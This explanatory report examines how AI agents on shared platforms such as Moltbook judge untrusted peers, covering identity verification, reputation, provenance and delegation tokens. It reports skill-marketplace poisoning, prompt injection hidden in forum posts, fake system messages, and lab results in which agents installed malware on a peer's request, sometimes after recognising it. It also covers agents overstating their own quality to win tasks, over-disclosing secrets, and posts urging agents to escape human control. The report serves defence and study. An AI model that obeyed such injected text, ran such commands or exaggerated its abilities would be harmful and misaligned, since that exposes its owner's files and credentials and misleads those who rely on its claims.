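# Trust and Reputation Between AI Agents on Shared Platforms as a Defence Against Manipulation

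## What is at stake when an agent acts on a stranger's message?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as running commands or paying for things, on behalf of an owner. Agents increasingly meet on shared platforms (forums, marketplaces and registries), where the agents of many owners read and respond to each other's content. An agent's peers, the other agents on its platform, usually work for people its owner doesn't know. Some of what they post is manipulation, meaning content written to make an agent believe or do something against its owner's interest. People who deal with strangers ask who they are, how they have behaved before and where their goods come from. Researchers and companies have proposed giving agents the same kinds of information. How much protection it offers depends on what an agent is about to do with a message.

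Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that launched in January 2026, lets AI agents post, comment and vote while humans watch. Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying the site, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026).

Many agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works on the owner's computer and, as Fortune notes, can open and manage the files on it. For example, a freelance bookkeeper might let her OpenClaw assistant read her files, run commands and use her accounts, and ask it to turn a folder of scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. The assistant then finds a Moltbook post in which an agent it has never dealt with recommends a skill package for exactly this job, claims that thousands of agents already use it, and explains how to install it.

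The bookkeeper is invented, but posts of this kind are real. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) collected 228,684 Moltbook posts from the site's first seventeen days and classed about 18% of them as toxic, manipulative or malicious, mostly for their rhetoric. Some of the malicious posts promoted untrusted skills. One advertised a new skill and asked for testers, and an agent that followed the instructions would have copied an unreviewed file from an outside server into its skills folder. The most-voted post on the forum was an agent's warning that "most agents install skills without reading the source", according to The Decoder's *Moltbook is a human-free Reddit clone where AI agents discuss cybersecurity*.

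### What installing a package hands over

A skill package is an installable set of instructions or code that gives an agent a new ability. It is usually a folder with one main document, which the agent loads into its context (the text the model works from), and sometimes scripts and reference material. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that a malicious package can therefore work through code that the agent runs or through directions that it reads and follows.

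In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 listings from two skill marketplaces and described installing a package as a grant of authority. Once installed, the package can direct the agent, which already holds the owner's files, network connection and passwords, but it gains no privileges beyond the agent's own. Half of the listings showed evidence that they could run commands on the operating system, and 13% showed evidence that they could reach credentials. Little of this is visible before installation. Package authors can list the tools their package uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header declared any, and 59% of those understated what the package could do.

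None of this makes a package malicious. A legitimate invoice converter has to read files, just as one that steals them does. The bookkeeper's assistant can get some idea of how bad the worst case would be from a package's capabilities, but it needs other evidence to judge how likely it is.

### Obeyed, believed or relied on

The post can harm the bookkeeper in three ways, and information about its sender is not equally useful against all of them.

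The assistant may obey the message. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read during its work, and the agent obeys text that it should treat as data. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, a platform where agents constantly read strangers' posts is particularly exposed. Knowing the sender gives little protection, because an agent that obeys skips the step of weighing the source. Even a trustworthy sender would not justify obedience, since the bookkeeper never authorised any forum member to give her assistant orders. Accounts can also fall into other hands. TechRadar reports that a misconfigured database exposed 1.5 million of Moltbook's API keys (the secret strings with which agents log in) within days of the launch, and anyone who took a key could post as its holder. A check on the sender can still reduce exposure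 if a separate program applies it first and keeps posts from unknown accounts away from the model.

Or the assistant may believe a false claim, such as that thousands of agents use the package. The sender's record is evidence here, so a claim deserves more weight if the peer's earlier ones have mostly proved true, though an honest peer can be mistaken or unknowingly repeat a dishonest peer's false claim. The assistant can also test many claims without knowing anything about who made them. *Building Knowledge Graphs About Political Agents in the Age of Misinformation* (2019) discusses trust as reliance on received information, meaning that an agent that trusts a claim acts on it without further analysis.

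The third danger is relying on the post as an offer of service. The assistant installs the package, or pays a peer to do the conversion, and the result depends on how the other party behaves, which the assistant cannot observe in advance. Judging the other party helps most in this case, because the assistant often has little else to go on. The sums are not always small. In *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey agents that buy and pay without a human approving each transaction. They cite an estimate that agents on one platform made over $3 million in deals with each other without escrow (where a third party holds the money until delivery), but caution that nobody has audited the figure.

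When the assistant installs a skill package such as the converter, the text inside becomes part of the instructions it follows. *SoK: Agentic Skills* (2026) describes packages whose documentation contained injected directions. Agents that loaded them ran malicious commands with their own legitimate tools, which bypassed any trust check on the skill itself. The assistant therefore has to judge, before it installs anything, whether to trust the package's writer, its publisher and the agent that recommended it, who may be three different parties.

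### Identity, reputation and provenance

Answering the question *Who sent this?* requires identity verification, which means checking that a message comes from the holder of a given key, account or credential, and sometimes checking who is behind that holder. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook's agents register with an API key and that linking an account to a human operator is optional. The bookkeeper's assistant may therefore see which account posted the recommendation but have no information about who runs it. When accounts are this easy to get, one party can run many of them to outvote others or vouch for itself, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

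Reputation is a summary of an agent's past conduct, which a platform builds from its own records or from the reports of others. Moltbook has a version called karma, a score shown on agents' profiles. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) defines reputation as an evaluation of an agent's reliability "based on hearsay", and a score is no better than the reports behind it. Reputation also depends on agents keeping the same identity, because an agent with a bad record can return under a new one, which is known as whitewashing.

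Provenance is where content came from and what has been done to it since. It matters even when the sender is trustworthy, because a respected agent may recommend in good faith a package that somebody else has altered. Some systems attach an integrity label to data to show whether an untrusted source could have influenced it. An attacker may try to get around such checks by laundering, which means passing content or reputation through a trusted step to hide its doubtful origin.

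An attack in early 2026 on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills, shows how little a registry may offer on any of these points. The firm Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January and disclosed a coordinated poisoning campaign on 1 February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that within days analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had contributed 677. The attackers needed only a single document and an account more than a week old to publish. ClawHub did not tie publications to a verified identity, so nobody could have distinguished the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance. The attackers also chose names that resembled those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings. This ranked the malicious packages above legitimate ones, so an assistant that relied on the ratings would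 have been worse off than one that ignored them.

Trust can rest on more than a sender's name and record. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares the protocols that companies and developers have proposed for interactions between agents and identifies six grounds for trust that those protocols rely on.

| Ground | What trust rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's own description of itself | Nobody has checked it |
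| Brief | Signed credentials, typically from a third party | Only as good as the issuer, and may be out of date |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the agent did or ran | Shows that a step took place as stated, not that it was harmless |
| Stake | Collateral that the agent loses if it misbehaves | Fails if nobody detects the misconduct, or if cheating pays more |
| Reputation | Ratings and history | Open to collusion and fake identities; newcomers have none |
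| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Reduces usefulness, and the limits can fail |

In these terms, the post about the invoice converter offers only a claim. Identity verification relies mostly on briefs, and provenance on both briefs and proofs. Hu and Rong warn that "verifiable identity is not the same as trustworthiness", though they regard it as a precondition for tracing misconduct afterwards. They conclude that no single ground for trust is enough and that high-impact actions should require proof and stake, with reputation as a supplementary signal. They treat constraint more as a substitute for trust than a measure of it, because if the assistant's owner limits what can go wrong, she has less need to know whom she is dealing with. Hu and Rong analysed designs without running experiments, so they could identify plausible weaknesses but not how often each one matters.

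### How much trust is enough

Trust here means an agent's estimate of how likely it is that relying on a peer will turn out well. *Contextual Trust* (2023) places such definitions among the "expected outcome" models that economists favour, and objects that they leave out trust that involves no calculation, such as an infant's trust in its carer. This narrow definition is enough for a program deciding whether to install a file.

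Write the estimate as *t*, a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the owner gains a benefit *b* if the peer is honest, suffers a loss *L* if it is not, and neither gains nor loses if the assistant ignores the post. The expected result of acting is *t* × *b* − (1 − *t*) × *L*. This is positive only when

*t* > *L* / (*L* + *b*).

According to *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust*, the sociologist James Coleman argued in 1990 that the decision to trust depends on the expected gain and loss.

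Suppose the converter would save the bookkeeper five dollars' worth of time, and a malicious package would cost her a thousand dollars in stolen credentials and repairs. With *b* = 5 and *L* = 1,000, the threshold is 1,000/1,005, or about 0.995, so the assistant should install the package only if it expects fewer than one such offer in about 200 to be dishonest. These numbers are illustrative, but small conveniences that require broad access typically have this kind of imbalance between benefit and loss. Doubling the benefit lowers the threshold only to 0.990. Reducing the loss has a much larger effect. If the assistant runs the converter in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) that contains the invoices but no passwords, and the worst-case loss falls to 20 dollars, a trust of 0.8 is enough. Constraint reduces *L*, whereas identity, reputation and provenance can only improve the estimate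 of *t*.

About one in twenty of the marketplace listings that Pandey and colleagues scanned received a threat verdict. If every verdict were right, a listing picked at random from their sample would merit a trust of 0.95, below the 0.995 threshold, and installing it would lose the bookkeeper about 45 dollars on average. An earlier study that they cite collected 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, roughly one in 630. At that rate, trust would be 0.998 and installing would gain her about three dollars on average. Whether she should install therefore depends on which estimate she uses, and neither is a dependable base rate. The first comes from automated verdicts whose precision is not yet known, while the earlier study ran only the 4,287 skills that already looked suspicious and may have missed other malicious ones. Both estimates also assume a listing picked at random, which does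 not describe a package that a stranger is promoting.

The rule also assumes that the assistant can estimate trust. *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (2013) separates how trustworthy a peer seems from how much confidence the estimate deserves, and an agent has almost no grounds for confidence in its estimate of a newcomer. Establishing trust near 0.995 takes a lot of evidence. Pandey and colleagues read 140 listings in full that their scanner had cleared and found no missed threats. At 95% confidence, they could conclude only that fewer than about 2.1% of cleared listings were threats, which is four times the rate the bookkeeper can accept. By the same arithmetic, it would take about 600 clean cases to get down to her limit.

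A manipulator can also influence the estimates directly. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing schemes tell stories that make the downside of recruiting friends and family look like a benefit, so that joining seems rational to people who would otherwise have refused. The unknown agent on Moltbook does much the same by claiming that the converter saves hours and that thousands already use it. If the assistant takes its values for *b*, *L* and *t* from the post, the attacker controls its decision.

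## How often do agents act on harmful content from other agents?

How much protection the bookkeeper's assistant needs depends on how often it reads harmful content and how often it acts on it. Exposure is the share of what an agent reads that is harmful, and compliance is the share of that harmful content the agent acts on. An agent that reads *n* posts, with exposure *e* and compliance *c*, takes *n* × *e* × *c* harmful actions on average. At an exposure of 1.5%, 1,000 posts contain about 15 harmful ones. An agent that acts on one in ten harmful posts will take one or two harmful actions per 1,000 posts read, while an agent that acts on one in a thousand will take about one per 67,000.

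Researchers have measured how much harmful content agents encounter on Moltbook and how often agents comply with such content in laboratories. Multiplying these results would give a misleading estimate of how often Moltbook agents act on harmful content, because the laboratory agents faced different messages from different kinds of sender.

### What agents come across on Moltbook

*When Agents Talk* gives the most detailed count of harmful content, covering 228,684 posts made by about 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February 2026. 10a Labs used a language model to separate harmful posts from benign ones and then sort the harmful ones into three classes, choosing the most severe if a post fitted several. The model labelled 41,793 posts, or 18.28%, as harmful. It classed 29,449 of these as manipulative, which here means rhetoric such as fear appeals, false authority and demands for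 obedience. Another 8,453 were classed as toxic, meaning insults and harassment. Only 3,378, or 1.48% of all posts, were classed as malicious, meaning scams, credential theft or harmful commands. The remaining 513 harmful posts received no class.

For an agent with access to files and accounts, the 1.48% is the better measure of the danger, because insults cannot install software. At that rate, an agent that read 50 posts picked at random would have a slightly better than even chance of seeing at least one malicious post, and after 200 posts the chance would be about 95%. Actual exposure may differ, because agents read what the site's feeds show them and the study counted posts rather than views.

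10a Labs grouped the malicious posts by meaning and found 74 classes of malicious behaviour. Some posts promoted untrusted skills, some asked for API keys, and others advertised free access to a language model through an outside server, whose operator could read everything the agent sent. Two accounts wrote all 207 posts in the largest class, a trading scam, whereas the 100 posts that tried to obtain API keys came from 85 accounts. Blocking a few accounts would therefore stop some kinds of attack but barely affect others. Avoiding disreputable parts of the forum would not keep an agent safe either, because harmful posts appeared in ordinary discussions of trading, tools and automation.

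A single operator can also flood the site. On 31 January, two accounts that probably belonged to the same person published 7,179 spam posts, 4,999 of them within one minute. If the model counted all of these as harmful, they made up 17% of the harmful posts, and the harmful share without them would be about 15.6%. Of the spam posts, 1,884 imitated a system message with instructions for agents to upvote and follow. The largest malicious class has only 207 posts, so most of these prompt injections were apparently put in another category, and the 1.48% may be too low.

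In early February, Moltbook added a CAPTCHA intended to admit only agents, whereas most websites use CAPTCHAs to keep programs out. People can still get past it, by hand or with a language model, and then post through the site's programming interface. The floods of 31 January are not evidence of this, because they happened before the CAPTCHA was added. How much of Moltbook people have written is disputed, but a harmful instruction is just as dangerous to its reader whether a person or an agent wrote it.

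The 18.28% deserves less confidence than the 1.48%. Reviewers at 10a Labs checked about 400 posts by hand and disagreed with the model most often over the manipulative class, which contains seven in ten of the harmful posts. They warn that this class may be too broad. A security expert also reviewed the posts that the model flagged as malicious. Even so, the second-largest group in that class is 181 predictions that civilisation will collapse, which may be misinformation but are not really technical attacks.

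Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, report a nearly identical figure for a different measure. They searched 39,026 posts for language that prompts a reader to act and found it in 7,173, or 18.4%. A post needed only one cue to count, and the cues include "do", "use" and "should", so a post advising agents to back up their files could be included. Their result shows that agents on Moltbook routinely tell each other what to do, but it doesn't measure how much of the advice is harmful.

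### What agents write in reply

None of these counts measures what readers did. The closest evidence from Moltbook is the comments agents left under posts. Manik and Wang sorted 5,712 comments by keyword into endorsements, warnings, hostile replies and everything else. Most fell into the last group. Replies to posts with action-inducing language were more often warnings, and slightly less often endorsements, than replies to other posts. Manik and Wang see this as a sign that agents regulate each other without human moderators. Across all posts, however, endorsements were more common than warnings.

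This finding has limits. A reply that contains "unsafe" or "risky" counts as a warning even if it agrees with a post that is itself a warning, such as the popular one about agents that install skills unread. Manik and Wang's data also probably contain only a small part of the discussion, since *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) collected 2.2 million comments on 232,000 posts from the site's first twelve days. Finally, a warning in the comments protects only the agents that read it before they act.

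Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched about 483,000 posts and comments for patterns typical of attacks and found 15,915 instances, roughly one in 30. Of the replies to attack posts, 7.5% were defensive, 4.9% were compliant, and 17.0% treated the attack as an interesting philosophical topic. Most of the rest were neutral. Many of the attacks invited philosophical discussion because they urged agents to free themselves from human control.

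The 4.9% figure is based on what agents wrote, so the true compliance rate could be higher or lower. An agent can write that it will follow an instruction and then do nothing, or it can run a command without mentioning it on the forum.

Some agents on Moltbook have harmed their owners. Brach and colleagues found API keys, passwords and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets in public posts, and Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like API keys. Neither team traced these leaks to requests from other agents, so the agents may have published the secrets unprompted.

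### Compliance in the laboratory

Laboratory tests can record agents' actions. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave agents command-line access to isolated virtual machines and tried to make them install malware there. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in versions dating from November 2024 to July 2025. Each agent had a short standing instruction to complete its tasks "efficiently and securely".

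The malicious command reached the agents in three ways. In direct injection, it was part of the user's own prompt. In poisoned retrieval, it was hidden in a document that the agent looked up to answer a harmless question. In the peer request test, one agent read the poisoned document but had no command line, so it passed the command to a partner that had one.

Each model faced six versions of the malicious prompt, with up to three runs of each, and counted as vulnerable if any run succeeded. This standard suits an attacker who can keep trying, but it makes the headline rates higher than the chance that a single attempt will work. For a finer measure, the last column of the table shows how many of the 108 model-prompt pairs led to an infection, based on Lupinacci and colleagues' results for each prompt.

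| Setting | Source of the command | Models that ran the malware at least once | Pairings that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user's prompt | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About 74% |
| Poisoned retrieval | A document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | About 58% |
| Peer request | Another agent in the same system | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 81% |

By this measure, commands from a peer worked only slightly better than direct ones. The difference was much larger for models that resisted commands from other sources. Llama 4 refused every direct and retrieved command but carried out four of the six from a peer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out none of the six retrieved commands but five of those from a peer. Exceptions included a DeepSeek model that obeyed all six direct commands but only four from a peer.

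Recognising an attack did not always prevent it. In the direct test, five models identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the sender from the effects of the command's wording and the receiving agent's instructions, although Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the 100% to trust between agents, which they regard as the only thing that changed. In the direct and retrieved versions, pushy and oddly spelled text surrounded the command. The partner agent received the bare command, so it had fewer signs of an attack to notice. It also had a standing instruction saying that other agents would call on it to carry out operations.

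Both agents belonged to one system, and one existed to carry out what its peer asked. The 100% figure is therefore evidence of default trust in colleagues and does not show how often an agent would obey a stranger on a shared platform. It could still matter to the bookkeeper if she used one agent to browse Moltbook and another to run commands. A stranger's instruction might get past the browsing agent and reach the other one as a colleague's request.

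Limiting the agents' tools stopped some attacks. The team repeated the tests with three models whose agents could only use a tool for checking network connections. Direct and retrieved attacks still succeeded against all three, but the peer's request failed every time because the partner agent picked out the network address it needed and ignored the rest. When the team substituted a more flexible tool that could start other programs, the peer's request worked again on all three models. Restricting tools therefore protects the owner only if the remaining tools cannot do the same damage.

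These 2025 rates apply to models now at least fifteen months old, and it remains unclear whether models from 2026 comply less often. Tests of single conversations would also miss slower attacks, in which an agent stores a stranger's claim in its memory and acts on it weeks later. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build over several sessions.

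### The price of trusting a colleague

An agent can also harm its owner by telling a peer more than the peer needs to know, even without obeying any hidden instruction. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that trust between agents improves their cooperation but also gives attackers more to exploit. The paper calls this the trust-vulnerability paradox.

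The experiment paired an agent that held sensitive information with one that asked for help. In one scene, a project manager's agent needs the total cost of a team for next quarter's budget. The other agent should give only the total, not names, individual salaries or home addresses. The researchers wrote 19 such scenes, set the holder's trust in the asker to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and recorded 1,488 exchanges. The main measure, the over-exposure rate, is the share of exchanges in which the answer contained more than the task required. The rates below come from AgentScope, one of three software frameworks used to run the agents.

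| Model | Low trust (0.1) | Default trust (0.5) | High trust (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Over-exposure rose with trust in all four models, but it also depended on the framework. At low trust, DeepSeek disclosed too much in 12% of exchanges under AgentScope and 38% under a framework called AutoGen, so low trust alone did not prevent over-exposure. Requests that were urgent or outside the agreed task led to over-exposure in 41% of cases, compared with 20% for impersonation attempts. The researchers think models can spot openly hostile requests more easily.

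This result follows partly from the experiment's design. The trust setting informed the holder about its peer, but it also adjusted how strictly the holder refused requests and how much detail it gave. Loosening those controls would be expected to increase disclosure. The experiment measures how much more an agent discloses when its designers make it less cautious with trusted peers. It does not show whether agents become less cautious on their own as they come to trust a peer. The measure is also strict, since its most cautious form counts any sensitive item as over-exposure.

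Evidence for the other half of the paradox, that trust improves cooperation, is weaker. Xu and colleagues report that task success rises with trust, but the success rates they give for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are the same as its over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite for the success rates plots over-exposure. More trust may well help agents work together, but these figures do not establish how much.

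They also tried two defences. The first divided the sensitive information among several holders, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. At high trust, this cut over-exposure from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 38% for Llama-3-8B. At low trust, the results were slightly worse than without the defence, because the extra messages between holders counted as minor exposure. The second added a guardian agent that checked answers before they went out, which cut over-exposure at high trust to 40% for DeepSeek and 36% for Llama-3-8B. With either defence, the agents still disclosed too much in more than a third of high-trust exchanges.

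The paradox complicates the threshold rule for deciding when to trust, because the rule treats trust *t* and the possible loss *L* as independent. If a system gives trusted peers more information or wider permissions, *L* rises with *t*, so a trusted peer can do more damage if it turns dishonest or an attacker takes it over.

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, try to solve this by making permissions depend on several kinds of trust. Their controller scores an agent separately on qualities such as the accuracy of its claims, its behaviour and whether it keeps to its role. It combines the scores, giving extra weight to the lowest, and withdraws a permission as soon as the combined score, or any single score the permission requires, falls below a threshold. An agent that stays agreeable while its claims become unreliable should therefore lose its riskier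 permissions.

The team proves that if the accuracy score falls to δ, the combined score cannot exceed κ × δ. Here κ = *w*^(1/*p*), where *w* is the smallest weight on any of the five scores and *p* is a negative number that sets how heavily low scores count. The limit is much tighter when *p* is more negative. With equal weights of 0.2 and *p* = −1, κ is 5, so an accuracy score of 0.1 limits the combined score to at most 0.5. With *p* = −5, κ is about 1.4 and the limit drops to 0.14.

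Nipu and colleagues checked these results in a numerical simulation, without language models. Their proofs also assume that the controller has an informative test for each kind of trust. A company may be able to run such tests on its own agents, but the bookkeeper has none for an account she has only met on Moltbook.

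## What does verifying an agent's identity establish?

The bookkeeper can't test the agent that recommended the invoice converter, but her assistant may be able to find out who runs that agent. Suppose the agent claims to belong to an accounting software company. If it uses A2A (Agent2Agent), Google's protocol that lets agents find each other and exchange tasks, it can support this claim with a signed Agent Card.

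### Checking an Agent Card

An Agent Card is a file in which an operator describes its agent. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give the agent's name, version and skills and the addresses where others can reach it, but a signature is optional. AG2's developer guide *Card signing* explains that a client knows an agent only through its card, so an attacker who alters or replaces an unsigned card can send the client's requests to a different machine or advertise skills that the agent doesn't have.

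Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The operator signs the card with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The bookkeeper's assistant would proceed as follows:

1. Download the card, typically from a fixed address on the operator's website.
2. Rewrite it in a standard form, with the fields in a set order and no extra spaces, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
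3. Read the key's name and the address of a key set from the signature, and download the public key from that address.
4. Check the signature with the key. If anyone has changed even one character of the content since the operator signed it, the check fails.
5. Decide whether to trust the key.

A2A's software kits include the signature check, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, so developers don't have to write it themselves. Deciding whom to trust is harder. An attacker can write a false card, sign it with his own key and include the address of his own key set, and the signature will be valid. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, notes that whoever runs the client still has to decide which issuers to accept and how to obtain their keys. The assistant needs a link between the key and something it already has reason to trust.

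A web domain is the simplest link between a key and a company. If the company publishes the key on its own site, a valid signature shows that whoever controls the site approved the card. This helps only if the assistant has the right address, since a criminal who registers a similar-looking domain can validly sign cards for that domain too.

A decentralised identifier (DID) needs no website or central registrar. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's controller generates a pair of keys, creates an identifier and publishes a document listing the public key on a blockchain. In trials on an Ethereum test network, delays stayed within seconds and fees below one dollar. A valid signature shows that the other agent controls the same identifier as last time. It does not show who the controller is, and a fraudster can create an identifier as easily as a legitimate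 company can.

The company could also present a credential, which is a signed statement from an issuer about an agent or its owner. The issuer might be a trade register that confirms the company exists. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) lists what the recipient has to establish: that the presenter holds the private key, that nobody has altered the credential, that it came from the stated issuer and that it is still valid. How much the assistant then learns about the company depends on how thoroughly the issuer checked it.

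Agent Cards are often public, so an impostor can present a copy of a genuine one. The assistant can detect an impostor by sending the peer a new random number and asking the peer to sign it. Only the holder of the private key can produce that signature, and a recorded signature from an earlier check won't match the new number. A Moltbook account that merely linked to the real company's card would fail this test.

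### On whose behalf, and within what limits

Even if the company does run the agent, it may not have authorised what the agent is doing now. A delegation chain records who gave an agent its authority and for what purpose. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes an Agent Identity Protocol that stores this record in a token, a signed permit the agent attaches to its requests. The protocol works with A2A and with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Prakash cites a security scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, all of which lacked authentication.

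In his example, a person asks a coordinating agent to research climate policy. The person's system signs the first block of the token, which permits searching and emailing, sets a budget of $5, allows up to three delegations and expires after 30 minutes. The coordinator gives the search to a specialist agent at another organisation and adds a block, signed with its own key, that names the specialist, removes the permission to email, cuts the budget to $1 and states the purpose.

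The specialist then sends the whole token to a search server. The server looks up the person's public key, checks both signatures and confirms that the token allows searching and has not expired. When the work is done, the specialist can add a final block with the cost and a digital fingerprint of the result.

Each new block can only narrow the permissions. If the specialist tried to restore permission to email, the server would reject the token. The budget is a weaker limit, because the server does not add up spending across requests. A specialist with a $1 ceiling could spend 60 cents twice unless other software tracks the total.

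The checks take very little time. On a single computer, they added 0.22 milliseconds to a tool call that otherwise took 0.30. In ten runs with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, extending and checking the token took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. These figures leave out delays between distant servers, but they give little reason to skip the checks to save time.

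Prakash also ran 600 attacks of six types, and AIP rejected them all. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the types. The other two broke AIP's rules on how often agents may delegate and on stating a purpose, which ordinary tokens do not contain. The test confirms that the software enforces its own rules. It does not cover threats that Prakash says the protocol cannot stop, including private key theft, false reports of results and agents that misuse permissions they hold. AIP's first version also has no working way to revoke a token early and relies on tokens that expire within an hour.

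A delegation chain can reduce the bookkeeper's possible loss *L* as well as improve her estimate of trust *t*. If she hires a peer to convert her invoices and gives it a token for only the invoice folder, a dishonest peer can steal the invoices but not her passwords. The token would not protect her from a malicious skill package, which runs with her assistant's own access and needs no token.

### Signed claims can still be false

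A signature shows who made a claim, but the claim may still be false. Operators describe their own agents' skills on an Agent Card, and signing the card does not confirm that the description is accurate. Xu, Liu and colleagues cite an analysis in which the security firm Trustwave found that a malicious agent could misuse its card to win most of the tasks on offer while passing every identity check.

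In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) tested how much damage such claims can do. He simulated ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, while three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. A router (a program that assigns tasks) chose agents either at random, by claimed quality, or by attested quality, meaning a score confirmed by someone other than the agent. Prakash repeated the comparison with three versions of Anthropic's Claude, the weakest of which claimed the highest quality.

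| How the router chose | Simulated agents (quality, 0 to 1) | Claude models (score out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| By self-claimed quality | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| By attested quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

In the simulation, the router that relied on the agents' claims about their quality gave all 100 tasks to the three that exaggerated. Prakash calls this the provenance paradox, because using information about quality led to a worse choice than having none. It happens whenever the agent with the highest claim is worse than the average agent. Prakash writes in the abstract that the paradox "emerges reliably", but it appeared in only 10 of the 36 combinations he tried, mostly when at least 30% of the agents were dishonest and their exaggerations were large.

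The benefit of attestation is less certain than it appears in the table. The simulated router received each agent's true quality, so the 0.95 is what a perfect assessor would achieve. With the Claude models, attestation did no better than random choice, and with only ten tasks, the 0.4-point gap between self-claimed and random choice could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet, the model attestation selected every time, was also the judge.

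Prakash proposes labelling each score with its source, such as the agent itself, measurements of its past work or a named issuer. The assistant could then ignore scores that agents gave themselves. His protocol does not yet include a system for issuing attested scores.

### A valid key in the wrong hands

An agent can be compromised without losing its key. If a hidden instruction in a forum post takes control of the company's agent, its next message will still carry a valid signature. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that attackers can inject prompts, steal credentials and abuse an agent's tools without changing the underlying model. The recipient cannot easily check for signs of compromise, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* does not require agents to reveal their plans or tools, a principle it calls "opaque execution". Otsuka and colleagues also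 cite figures according to which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, so checking the key may not even show which agent sent a message.

The agent behind a key can also change. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) describes an operator who registers a valid identifier, builds a good reputation and then secretly replaces the model with a malicious one. A new system prompt (the standing instructions that shape an agent's behaviour) could have the same effect, and in either case every signature would remain valid.

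Ownership can change too. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, represents each identity as a token that its owner can transfer. A buyer takes over the identifier and the history that others associate with it. Identities without such tokens can also be transferred. Under the DID rules that Xu, Liu and colleagues set out, anyone with an authorised private key can update the document that lists the keys, so a buyer who obtains the key can replace it with a new one and lock out the seller.

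Some transfers are legitimate, for example when one company buys another. A cautious reader could treat the agent as a newcomer after each recorded transfer. This works for token transfers, which are visible on the blockchain, but not when someone secretly hands over a private key.

Ramil and colleagues propose recording a fingerprint of the model and comparing the agent's behaviour with it over time. This is difficult because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, a model can give different answers to the same input. A strict test would raise false alarms, while a loose one might miss a replacement that behaves normally until it has access to something worth stealing. AgentDID instead requires the agent to provide evidence about its context and workload at the time of the interaction. This suits a changing agent better than a credential issued months ago, but even if the agent described its workload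 honestly, the bookkeeper would not learn what it intends to do with her invoices.

### Agents or people on Moltbook?

A valid key does not show whether an agent or its owner decided what to post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to infer this from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents check Moltbook on a schedule, at least four hours apart, and decide each time whether to post. Li reasoned that regular gaps between posts suggest an agent acting on its own, while irregular gaps suggest that a person is prompting it.

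Li measured how irregularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the site's first fourteen days, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

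The inference behind these figures is weak. Li did not know how any of the accounts were really operated, and excluded 82% of them because they had posted too rarely. Timing was not associated with promotional wording or with the owners' profiles. Li's main evidence comes from an outage after a security breach, when Moltbook reset all logins and owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports in one passage that irregular accounts returned first and made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, but in another that the scheduled agents resumed before human operators came back. Li also says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart.

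An outage can also make a regular agent look irregular. An agent that posted every four hours for five days, apart from one 44-hour gap, would score about 1.3 and count as human-influenced unless the analyst removed the gap. The 54.8% figure is therefore better evidence of irregular posting than of human direction.

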